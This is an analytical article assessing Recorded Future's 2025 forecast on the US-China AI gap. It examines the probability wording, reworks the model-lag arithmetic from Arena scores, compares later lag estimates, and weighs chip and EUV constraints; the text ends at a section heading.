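# Recorded Future's "Measuring the US-China AI Gap": how the 2025 assessment was made and how far its forecast can be trusted

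## What the report asked and how to read its forecast

Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, published on 8 May 2025, is a 43-page comparison of the American and Chinese artificial intelligence industries. Its main conclusion is a forecast that China is "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States in AI by 2030, the year by which the Chinese government wants to lead the world. The authors also estimated that Chinese models were then three to six months behind American ones.

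### Who wrote it, and why then

Recorded Future is a Boston-based company that sells threat intelligence, which is information about hackers, fraudsters and hostile governments that customers use to protect themselves. In 2025 it had more than 1,800 business and government clients. The payments company Mastercard completed its purchase of the firm from Insight Partners on 20 December 2024, for an agreed $2.65 billion (Mastercard, 2024). It still owned the firm in late November 2026, when it described Recorded Future as "a Mastercard company" (Mastercard, 2026).

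Insikt Group, Recorded Future's threat research division, wrote the report. Its analysts have backgrounds in government, law enforcement, the military and intelligence, which helps explain why the report uses "likely" and "almost certainly" as often as a US intelligence agency would. Recorded Future sells warnings about threats, so it has some interest in readers believing they need them. The report's headline is fairly calm, though, and Insikt Group compared the mood of early 2025 to the Cold War fear of a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that did not exist.

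Outsiders can check some parts of the report much more fully than others. Insikt Group printed the monthly scores behind its model comparison in an appendix, so anyone can rework them. But readers who are not Recorded Future customers have to take the figures on Chinese government spending largely on trust. The charts of research money at the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a state AI "megaproject" all carry the footnote "Sources held by Recorded Future", and the full study of central government funding is on the company's customer platform, the Intelligence Cloud.

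Insikt Group took its question from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. The plan set three milestones: to catch up with advanced AI by 2020, to make "major breakthroughs" by 2025 and to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030. It covered theory, technology and applications, so having the best chatbot would not be enough to fulfil it. Its drafters acknowledged that China lacked, among other things, breakthroughs in basic theory and high-end chips at the time.

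The US-China AI gap was a subject for specialists until 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. R1 works through a problem in written steps before it answers, and it competed with o1, OpenAI's best model of that kind. The following week Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in US history, and headlines compared R1's release to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Recorded Future thought the surprise was misplaced. Its Insikt Group attributed R1 to long-term investment and the need to economise on chips. It also judged that the Chinese government almost certainly regards its 2025 milestone as met, with the 2030 milestone still to come.

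### Six pillars and a verdict on each

Insikt Group compared the United States and China on six "pillars": funding, regulation, talent, diffusion, model performance and compute. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy and government. Model performance concerns frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, and the model lag is how many months the best Chinese model trails the best American one. Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Some developers also improve their models by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

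Compute is the processing power available to train and run models. It comes mostly from AI accelerators, which are chips suited to AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend. US export controls limit sales to China of advanced accelerators and the tools for making them.

| Pillar | Insikt Group's verdict in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Funding | Split: China likely ahead in government-led money overall, the US far ahead in private investment |
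| Regulation | Chinese rules likely slow down products meant for the public, but are unlikely to impede frontier advances |
| Talent | US likely ahead, by a shrinking margin |
| Diffusion | No clear leader overall; China ahead on patents |
| Model performance | US likely three to six months ahead, with the gap closing |
| Compute | US ahead; China unlikely to meet its own demand for AI accelerators |

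Insikt Group concluded from this that China "either trails behind or does not clearly lead" on every pillar. That seems to conflict with a finding on the next page, that Chinese government-led funding probably exceeds what US federal and state governments invest. Both can be true, because the funding pillar contains several comparisons. The US federal government probably spends slightly more on civilian AI than China's central government does. China probably leads once provincial and city funding is added, mainly because of guidance funds, which pool public and private capital and invest it in companies. When private investment is also counted, the US leads by a wide margin.

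So China probably leads on one part of the pillar, but it does not lead overall. Even that lead is uncertain. Guidance funds include private money, so "government-led" is a loose label, and Recorded Future warned that the study behind the estimate used a very broad definition of an AI company.

Insikt Group did not give a rule for combining its evidence, so readers cannot tell how much weight a yuan of state money gets relative to a dollar of venture capital, or funding relative to chips. Someone who thinks that patient state investment matters more than private money could score the funding pillar differently on the same evidence. For regulation, even the meaning of "leading" is unclear, since China was first to write detailed rules and Insikt Group counted those rules partly as a handicap.

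Diffusion is the bigger difficulty. Insikt Group wrote that diffusion, rather than innovation, will "very likely" decide which country benefits most from AI, but it could not determine which country was ahead on diffusion. Patents favoured China, though a patent application is only a proxy for use. Because diffusion is one of the pillars with no clear verdict, the forecast has to rely on the others, above all on compute.

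### The forecast, word by word

"Measuring the US-China AI Gap" forecasts in its closing pages that "China is unlikely to sustainably surpass the US on its desired timeline." Most of the difficulty in interpreting this forecast comes from two of those words and a condition that Insikt Group attached to them.

"Unlikely" has a numerical meaning in this forecast. On the last page, Insikt Group states that its expressions of probability are consistent with Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the standard for written analysis in the US intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, issued the directive as *Analytic Standards* (2015). It divides probabilities from 1 to 99% into seven ranges, each with its own term, and "unlikely" covers 20 to 45%. The forecast therefore favours the US but leaves China a substantial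 chance, about one in three at the middle of the range. Insikt Group could have used either of two stronger terms, "very unlikely" (5 to 20%) or "almost no chance" (1 to 5%), but did not.

It seems safer to read "unlikely" as "less probable than not, but far from negligible" than as a range with exact limits of 20 and 45 percent. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. By this account, analysts wrote "likely" and "unlikely" because the words worked, and seldom consulted the scale. This is one person's recollection of government practice, and Insikt Group may be stricter.

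ODNI also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment are. An analyst can hold a 30% estimate with high or low confidence. Insikt Group reported low confidence in its estimate of Chinese central government spending but gave no confidence level for its 2030 forecast, so a reader cannot tell how readily Insikt Group would have revised it.

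"Sustainably surpass" is harder to interpret, because Insikt Group never said what would count. Suppose that a Chinese model is the best in the world for three months in 2028 and an American one then retakes the lead. The forecast would still hold, since Insikt Group expected that Chinese models might outperform American ones "at times or in some sectors". Now suppose that from 2029 Chinese factories, hospitals and ministries use AI far more than American ones do, while the best models remain American. China would perhaps have surpassed the US if the test is diffusion, but not if it is the best model. Insikt Group also set no minimum duration for a sustained lead, so it is unclear how to judge one that begins in, say, the spring of 2030.

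The report's wording also varies. Its technology chapter called it unlikely that China would "surpass US AI capabilities by 2030", omitting "sustainably", and cited constraints such as compute. This is a stronger claim, because China is at least as likely to surpass the US at all as to do so sustainably. A brief Chinese lead would refute this forecast but not the one about a sustained lead. Both probabilities could fall within the same 25-point range, but anyone quoting the assessment should know which version they are using.

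ODNI asks analysts to be precise about the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, partly so that others can check afterwards whether they were right. Insikt Group did reasonably well on likelihood and nearly as well on timing. It was not precise enough about the nature of the outcome, so two fair-minded people could disagree in 2031 about whether the forecast came true.

### The condition in the first footnote

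In a footnote to the executive summary, Insikt Group said its forecast assumes that American AI development can probably keep up "its current pace and advantages". It repeated this condition in the main text of the closing pages. The range of 20 to 45% is therefore the chance that China pulls ahead if the US keeps going as it was in early 2025, not the overall chance that China pulls ahead.

To get from one to the other, let K stand for the US keeping its pace and advantages, and S for China sustainably surpassing it. Then

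P(S) = P(S given K) × P(K) + P(S given not K) × P(not K).

Insikt Group estimated only the first term on the right-hand side, but the rest can matter too. As an invented example, suppose China's chance is 30% if the US keeps its advantages and 60% if it loses them, and the US has a 70% chance of keeping them. The overall chance is then 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30, or 39%. As long as China's chance is higher when the US loses its advantages, the unconditional figure must be higher than the conditional one. How much higher depends on the probability that the US keeps them, which Insikt Group described only as "likely".

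"Measuring the US-China AI Gap" named several risks, some of which would damage the US directly. A Chinese attempt to take Taiwan by force would threaten the supply of semiconductors to American AI companies, and the Trump administration's tariffs posed a smaller risk to that supply. The authors also worried about early cuts to public science funding and the loss of immigrant talent.

Insikt Group assumed that the US would keep its current advantages, but in the same closing pages it predicted that the country's immigration advantage "is likely to continue declining at an accelerated rate". The assumption can still hold if it means American advantages on the whole. Even so, Insikt Group expected part of it to fail and did not say how much that would change its estimate. Under ODNI's standard, analysts should explain what follows if an assumption proves wrong.

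The remaining risks are technical and could favour either country. Recorded Future listed new AI architectures and training techniques, the use of synthetic (machine-generated) data to get round a shortage of human text, and systems of AI agents that act and cooperate on their own, especially in robotics. A new architecture that needed far fewer chips would presumably help China most, because it is short of them, while one that rewarded greater computing power would widen the American lead. Insikt Group thought surprises of some kind were almost certain to continue, which is another reason to treat the forecast as a snapshot from May 2025.

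### What readers make of "unlikely"

All this assumes the reader knows that "unlikely" stands for a range of numbers, which most readers don't. In a 2019 paper, *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested how well people infer the ICD 203 meanings of probability words in sentences from real US intelligence reports. They recruited 924 members of the public, a little over half of them Australian, and split them at random into four groups. One group saw the numbers in brackets after each probability word, a second could click through to a table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and the control group got no numbers. Everyone then gave the lowest, highest and best figures they thought the authors had in mind.

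The researchers scored each answer by its overlap with the official range. If somebody took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%, and the official range is 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 66% with numbers in the text and 32% in the control group. The table raised it only to 39%, and fewer than half of the people who had the table opened it.

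"Unlikely" had the worst results of the four expressions tested. Readers' best estimates for it averaged 29% when it appeared in report sentences and 22% when Wintle and colleagues asked about the word alone. Both averages are within the official range but below its midpoint, and individual answers varied widely. The participants came from the Australian public, whereas some of Recorded Future's readers must know the standard well. But Insikt Group put no numbers beside its probability words and mentioned ICD 203 only on the last page, so its readers faced conditions close to those in which participants did badly.

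Press coverage erred in both directions. OODA Loop's *Can Cybersecurity Keep Up In the AI Arms Race?*, a short brief for a technology and security audience, correctly reported the three-to-six-month lag. But it also described DeepSeek and other Chinese models as "poised to overtake their American counterparts" and attributed this view to Insikt Group, which had judged that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead. The brief's reasons (subsidies, home-grown talent, partnerships between state, industry and universities, and open source) follow the executive summary's paragraph on Chinese strengths. It uses nothing from the next paragraph, on Chinese weaknesses. The brief condenses a longer article, so the error may have originated in either one. It is an easy mistake to make because Insikt Group did write that the gap was closing, which sounds like a prediction that China will overtake the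 US.

A day after the report came out, Apostol (2025) summarized it much more closely for the news site TechNadu in *China Gains Ground in Generative AI, Closing In on US Technology Advancement*. The article included the chip shortage, the talent gap and the weak private investment, but it ended by saying that American strengths were "ensuring that it remains at the forefront" of the race. The report had given a 55 to 80% chance that the US would stay ahead, provided it kept its advantages. Apostol left out both the probability and the condition, and so presented the forecast as certain.

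## How to measure the lag between Chinese and American models

Readers can check Recorded Future's estimate that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones with simple arithmetic on the monthly scores in its Appendix B, though it is too early to check the 2030 forecast. The lag estimate holds up fairly well for the period it covers, but it relies on user votes, which give shorter lags than some other measures do.

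### What an Elo rating measures

The scores come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put the same question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer, as the investment firm BOND describes it. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

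P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes. A model rated 400 points higher than another should win about 91% of the votes, or ten for every one it loses.

For each month from January 2024 to March 2025, Insikt Group listed the top-rated American model and the top-rated Chinese one. In January 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had 1195 points and Yi-34B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI, had 1070. With d = 125, the term 10^(−125/400) is about 0.49, so P is 1/1.49, or 67%. By January 2025, when R1 came out, the gap was 24 points and P was 53%, so someone comparing the two countries' best models would have picked the Chinese one about 47 times in 100. In March 2025 the gap was 49 points and P was 57%.

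The four-digit ratings are not exact. According to Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, Stanford University's AI Index 2025, which used the same website, found a gap of 103 points in January 2024 and 23 in February 2025. Insikt Group found gaps of 125 and 41 for those months. Perhaps the two teams copied the ratings at different times, since ratings shift as votes come in. In Appendix B, for example, o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1, has 1355 points in September 2024 and 1336 a month later.

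### From points to months

Insikt Group did not explain how it turned points into months. A simple rule is to take the best Chinese score in a given month and find the first month in which an American model scored at least as high. In May 2024, for example, the best Chinese model, 01.AI's Yi-Large, had 1238 points. An American model first reached that score in March 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had 1253, so the lag was two months.

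| Month | Best Chinese score | First American score at least as high | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1238 (Yi-Large) | 1253, March 2024 | 2 |
| June 2024 | 1240 (Yi-Large) | 1253, March 2024 | 3 |
| July 2024 | 1240 (Yi-Large) | 1253, March 2024 | 4 |
| August 2024 | 1239 (Yi-Large) | 1253, March 2024 | 5 |
| September 2024 | 1256 (Qwen2.5) | 1260, April 2024 | 5 |
| October 2024 | 1286 (Yi-Lightning) | 1289, May 2024 | 5 |
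| November 2024 | 1287 (Yi-Lightning) | 1289, May 2024 | 6 |
| December 2024 | 1315 (DeepSeek-V3) | 1316, August 2024 | 4 |
| January 2025 | 1357 (DeepSeek-R1) | 1365, November 2024 | 2 |
| February 2025 | 1362 (DeepSeek-R1) | 1365, November 2024 | 3 |
| March 2025 | 1362 (DeepSeek-R1) | 1365, November 2024 | 4 |

The average is just under four months, and nine of the 11 values are between three and six, so "three to six months" is a fair summary of these data.

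Insikt Group also said that the lag was shortening, but its own table gives less support for this claim. The gap fell from 107 points to 51 between April and May 2024, then showed no clear trend. In March 2025 it was 49 points, almost the same as ten months earlier, while the lag had grown from two months to four.

Much of the change in the lag comes from release dates. While Yi-Large stayed at about 1240 points from May to August 2024, the lag grew by a month every month, regardless of what American companies did. Qwen2.5 and Yi-Lightning then kept the lag at five months in September and October, and it first fell in December, when DeepSeek-V3 came out. A lag measured on the day of a big Chinese release will look shorter than one measured just before it.

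### Where the calculation strains

The rule cannot give an exact lag for the first four months of the table, January to April 2024. The best Chinese scores in those months range from 1070 to 1153, and the lowest American score in Appendix B is 1187, so American models must have passed those levels before the table begins. For instance, the rule shows only that the lag in April 2024 was at least three months.

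A rougher method is to divide the gap by the speed of American progress. The top American score rose by 216 points in 14 months, or about 15 a month. At that speed, the 125-point gap of January 2024 equals a lag of about eight months. This assumes that progress was equally fast in 2023, which it may not have been, but the estimate casts some doubt on Insikt Group's statement that the lag had stayed between three and six months since January 2024.

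Insikt Group wrote that R1 cut the lag to "under three months" by reaching a score similar to that of o1, which it dated to September 2024. But R1's score is from January 2025, four months later. The table suggests an explanation. R1 had 1357 points in January, two more than o1-preview had in September. If the lag is counted from the first American model to score at least as high as R1, o1-preview falls just short and the count starts with a Google model in November, which makes the lag two months.

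That two-point difference in rating gives an expected vote share of 50.3%, and o1-preview's rating moved by 19 points in a month. We cannot tell from the votes which model was better, yet one answer gives a lag half as long as the other. Elsewhere Insikt Group dated o1 to 17 December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version, only 34 days before R1. Four months seems the most defensible estimate of the lag, because R1 and o1-preview were practically level.

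### What the votes miss

Arena ratings are good evidence of what people like in a chatbot, but weaker evidence of whether a model can find a software flaw or carry out a week's research. Voters may prefer a longer, friendlier or better formatted answer to a more accurate one, especially if the question is about law or programming and they can't check the details. And when both models answer an easy question well, the vote doesn't show which would do better on a hard one.

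The ratings also cover only the models that companies let outsiders use. The real lag is longer than the public one if American companies wait longer to release their best models than Chinese companies do, and shorter if Chinese companies wait longer.

The assessment compares only each country's top model, so the monthly scores would look the same whether one company or several had produced a country's leading models. In Appendix B, four American companies and three Chinese ones held their country's top place at some point. The scores also don't show where a model's abilities came from. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, separates abilities that rest on China's own chips, talent and data from those derived from the US, for example by distillation or smuggled chips. Two models with the same lag could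 differ greatly in how well their makers would manage without American help.

### The price of R1

Insikt Group thought a slightly weaker model could still win customers if it was cheap enough, and R1 was its main example. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. R1 was close behind o1 on the two tests in the same comparison, scoring 90.8% against 91.8% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 71.5% against 75.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

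A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it uses more tokens. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) therefore compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, by what each cost on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

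Prices for the strongest Chinese models have also moved closer to those of American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in October 2026, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that this was the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The price comparisons use different pairs of models, so they don't show a trend, but the 27-fold price gap of early 2025 looks exceptional.

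### Estimates since May 2025

Stanford's AI Index 2026 is the closest successor to Insikt Group's method, since it also uses Arena ratings. According to Futurism's quotations from the index, the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, and the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Fortune*'s report on the index that China had nearly closed the gap. Percentage leads are hard to interpret on the Elo scale because it has no natural zero. Applied to the top score in Appendix B, 1411, a 2.7% lead would be 38 points, or about 55% of votes, slightly less than the 49-point lead in March 2025. The changes in first place also fit Insikt Group's expectation that Chinese models might sometimes lead.

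In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) instead counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on the Progress Index. This index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release.

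The lag also depends on the choice of release date. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, 12 days before the weights came out. The earlier date is arguably better for comparing countries, and it shortens the lag at release to 52 days.

On the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026. Epoch AI's October 2025 figure was three months. For Chinese models, it found an average lag of seven months, ranging from four to 14, but that average covers a longer period and includes older models. The two groups of models also differ. Amazon's Ergo, for example, is open-weight but American, and by Raschka's count it was 175 days behind when its weights came out.

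CAISI reached a much worse result for China in May 2026, estimating that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. Its method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together, as if the models were students taking an exam. A model's chance of solving a question depends on the difference between its ability and the question's difficulty, much as the Elo formula uses the difference between two players' ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in CAISI's main comparison, scored 1260. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a question that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

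Several other estimates cover only cyber capabilities, such as finding software flaws and breaking into networks. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but the differences were large. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20 flaws on average.

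AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.AI) and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates vary partly because they cover different models on different dates, but they also differ for the same model. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies almost the same dating rule as Raschka to another Artificial Analysis index, the Intelligence Index, and its results allow two more comparisons.

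| Model | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 4 months (Arena votes in Appendix B) | 9.8 months (Intelligence Index) |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2 months (Arena votes in Appendix B) | 130 days (Progress Index, from Raschka) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 months (Intelligence Index) | About 8 months (CAISI) |

Raschka's figure of 130 days for R1 matches the time between OpenAI's release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the release of R1. This supports the estimate that R1 lagged by four months rather than two.

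The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement over how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags. The model was only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not have trained on. The American lead was small on familiar tests. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of competition mathematics problems and DeepSeek's model scored 97%. The lead was much larger on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, where GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model scored 44%.

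This pattern may arise because developers tune their models to well-known tests, deliberately or not, and because a test on which all models score above 90% can't separate the best ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar split, with open models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. CAISI is a US government agency, so some readers will want confirmation from elsewhere, but this separate analysis makes it hard to attribute CAISI's eight-month estimate to national bias.

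Comparisons over several years are also difficult because tests become outdated. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divided its history of open models into eras and judged the first era by the benchmarks that mattered at the time. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index between versions, which is why Raschka preferred the Progress Index. The choice of index also affects how Kimi K3.1 Pro compares with Claude Fable 5.1. Willison reported that Kimi scored 55 on the Intelligence Index at launch, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53. On the Progress Index, however, Fable 5.1 had already reached Kimi's level.

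### Whether the lag has shrunk

The fairest way to judge how the lag has changed is to follow one measure at a time. On the Progress Index, the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the Arena ratings, the American lead was probably a little smaller in March 2026 than a year earlier. AISI estimates the lag in cyber at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On Epoch AI's general index, however, the lag grew from three months to four.

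The lag has probably shortened slightly since May 2025. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is a lag of about three months in general ability on public tests and six months or more in cyber. For unfamiliar tasks, the best evidence is still CAISI's figure of eight months. That figure may be out of date, because CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro six months before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

The lag could also grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months in a headline. This number appears to be a conditional forecast. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that their lag could grow to nine months, from roughly three to six, if they lost all access to distillation. Insikt Group gave the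 same three-to-six-month range in May 2025.

Slower releases would have a similar effect. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects the wait to grow to 12 months or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A model that is three months behind at release is nine months behind when its successor arrives six months later. If the successor takes a year, the lag reaches 15 months, unless another Chinese company releases a better model first.

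## How to compare chips, money and talent

A shortage of computing power could slow Chinese model releases, and was the main reason Insikt Group doubted that China would overtake the United States by 2030. The group argued that better models need more computing power, which requires advanced AI accelerators, and that chips below 7 nanometres require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns. It thought China was unlikely to build EUV machines by 2030, or to produce enough chips with them if it did.

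The claim about EUV is the best supported. The claim that better models need more compute is weaker, partly because Insikt Group itself collected evidence against it.

### Whether better models need more compute

Recorded Future based this claim on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably with size and training data. But DeepSeek found ways to do more with fewer chips. Its model uses only part of its network for each token, and its engineers programmed Nvidia's chips in a lower-level language than usual. In March 2025, Chinese data centres were reportedly running at about 20% of capacity and GPU rental prices had fallen, which would be unexpected if China were short of compute.

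Reasoning models such as R1 do much of their computation while answering, so developers want data centres near their users. Insikt Group thought this would reduce demand for giant training clusters and leave many data centres in China's rural west in the wrong place. This seems to affect where China should put its chips more than how many it needs, since the extra computation during answering also uses chips. The 20% figure may also reflect poor siting and hasty construction.

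By 2026 there was little sign of a glut of compute in China. Daily use of Chinese models rose from about 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to about 140 trillion in March 2026, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a brief from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The brief also describes compute in China as scarce.

A country also can't easily keep an efficiency gain to itself. Suppose the US has three times as many chips as China, and a Chinese company finds a way to train models with a third of the compute. The two countries are level until American companies copy the method, and then the US regains its three-to-one advantage. Copying is fairly easy because DeepSeek publishes much of its work. Alibaba has used techniques from both Google and DeepSeek.

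The best evidence against a tight link between compute and performance is that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed even though American companies spent far more on data centres. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), reports that they spent five times as much as Chinese companies in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. It attributes the narrowing to better algorithms, but also to distillation, evasion of export controls and loopholes in them. Compute matters less than Insikt Group thought if better algorithms explain most of the narrowing, but if the other factors do, Chinese developers still depend on large amounts of compute, some of it American.

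### Counting chips

Insikt Group cited estimates that the US would have 14.31 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and China 4.8 million. The figures came from SemiAnalysis and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The US lead is about three to one, but only if all chips are counted equally.

Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly delivers 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100. If all 4.8 million Chinese accelerators were 910Cs and all the American ones were H100s, China would have the equivalent of 2.9 million H100s and the American lead would be five to one. Neither assumption is true, since China also owns Nvidia chips and both countries have older and newer models. But Goujon and colleagues quote Epoch AI figures for April 2025 that imply about the same ratio, with the US at 75% of the world's AI compute and China at 15%.

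Even a chip count adjusted for performance doesn't show how the chips are distributed or who uses them. Training a large model requires many chips in one place with fast connections between them, so 200,000 chips in one cluster are more useful for training than the same number spread across 50 cities. In early 2025 the American company xAI had a cluster of that size. A national count also leaves out the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. CSIS argued that China might catch up quickly by concentrating its resources, so the ratio of the two countries' chip counts doesn't show what each can do with its chips.

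### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, reportedly rose from 20% to 40% in about a year, doubling the number of usable chips per wafer. Reaching 60%, which was Huawei's target and the industry standard, would increase that number by another 50%.

Huawei's production was still small. It made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 and planned to make 300,000 more in 2025, plus 100,000 910Cs. Together these would make up an eighth of China's estimated 4.8 million accelerators, so most of the others presumably came from abroad. Some 910Bs also reportedly contained chips made by TSMC, the industry-leading Taiwanese company, so Huawei's output is an imperfect measure of what Chinese factories can produce.

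Goujon and colleagues estimate that in 2027 Huawei could get enough processors for about 1.2 million Ascend chips if a quarter of China's 7nm capacity goes to them and yields are poor, or for more than 6 million if half the capacity does and the yield is 50%. Doubling the share of capacity explains a factor of two, and yield must explain the remaining factor of about 2.5, so the "poor" yield is roughly 20%. If reports from early 2025 were right, Huawei had already passed that yield, and the lowest figure looks too pessimistic. For comparison, Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

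However, Insikt Group's argument leaves out high-bandwidth memory, which could limit China's accelerator output before the lack of EUV does. Accelerators need these stacks of memory chips to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85% of the market, and the American company Micron has the rest. US rules ban sales of this memory to China. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT was aiming for mass production in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues still considered its plans unproven that August.

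### Whether China needs EUV

SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that supplies Huawei, already makes 7nm chips without EUV, using older machines that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A factory can print finer patterns with these machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure raises the cost and the chance of defects. According to Goujon and colleagues, SMIC can't go below 7nm without large losses of yield. The barrier is therefore partly cost, which a government that cares more about supply than profit may be willing to pay.

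China could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix, a system of 910C chips, uses 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing power. But Goujon and colleagues estimate that in 2030 China will have enough electricity to run the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia-equipped data centres, which would be ample to match American compute.

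China lacks the factories to make enough advanced chips. TSMC's capacity below 7nm is more than 11 times SMIC's and Huawei's capacity at 7nm. China would therefore be short of accelerators even if 7nm chips were good enough, which supports Insikt Group's conclusion for a slightly different reason.

Building an EUV machine and producing chips with it in bulk are also separate problems, and Insikt Group thought China was unlikely to solve either by 2030. A prototype that generates EUV light, or even prints a few test chips, would be evidence about the first problem but not much about the second. In May 2025 there was little evidence on either. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology had announced a light source, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment had filed a patent for another. The Dutch company ASML made 99% of the world's EUV machines.

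Chinese toolmakers have since advanced in almost every other area. Sales by the five largest grew by 36% a year in the seven quarters after the second quarter of 2024, while the five leading foreign suppliers' sales in China fell by 3% a year. Naura, the biggest Chinese toolmaker, sells nearly every kind of chipmaking tool except lithography machines.

### Why estimates of the manufacturing lag vary

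Recorded Future put China's lag in chipmaking at anything from five to 15 years, depending on the page.

| Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Five years | China's average lag in leading-edge production since 2008 |
| At least five years | Insikt Group's own estimate of China's lag behind TSMC |
| Five and a half years | SMIC's lag behind TSMC in making 7nm chips, according to Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel |
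| Ten years | China's lag behind the leading edge, also according to Gelsinger |
| Ten to 15 years | China's lag behind the West without EUV machines, according to ASML's head, Christophe Fouquet |

The shorter estimates mostly measure how long ago the leader did what the follower does now, as the model lag does. The longer ones appear to project how long China would need to reach the newest chips without EUV machines. These matter more for the 2030 forecast, but they are also more speculative. Fouquet sells EUV machines, so he has a commercial reason to stress how much they matter.

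A backward-looking lag can grow even while a factory improves. If SMIC raises its yield but stays at 7nm while TSMC moves to 2nm, SMIC's output increases but its lag still grows every year. Insikt Group was inconsistent about whether the five-year gap would close, calling it "likely to persist" in one passage and writing in another that it would almost certainly close over time.

### Export controls as a brake and a spur

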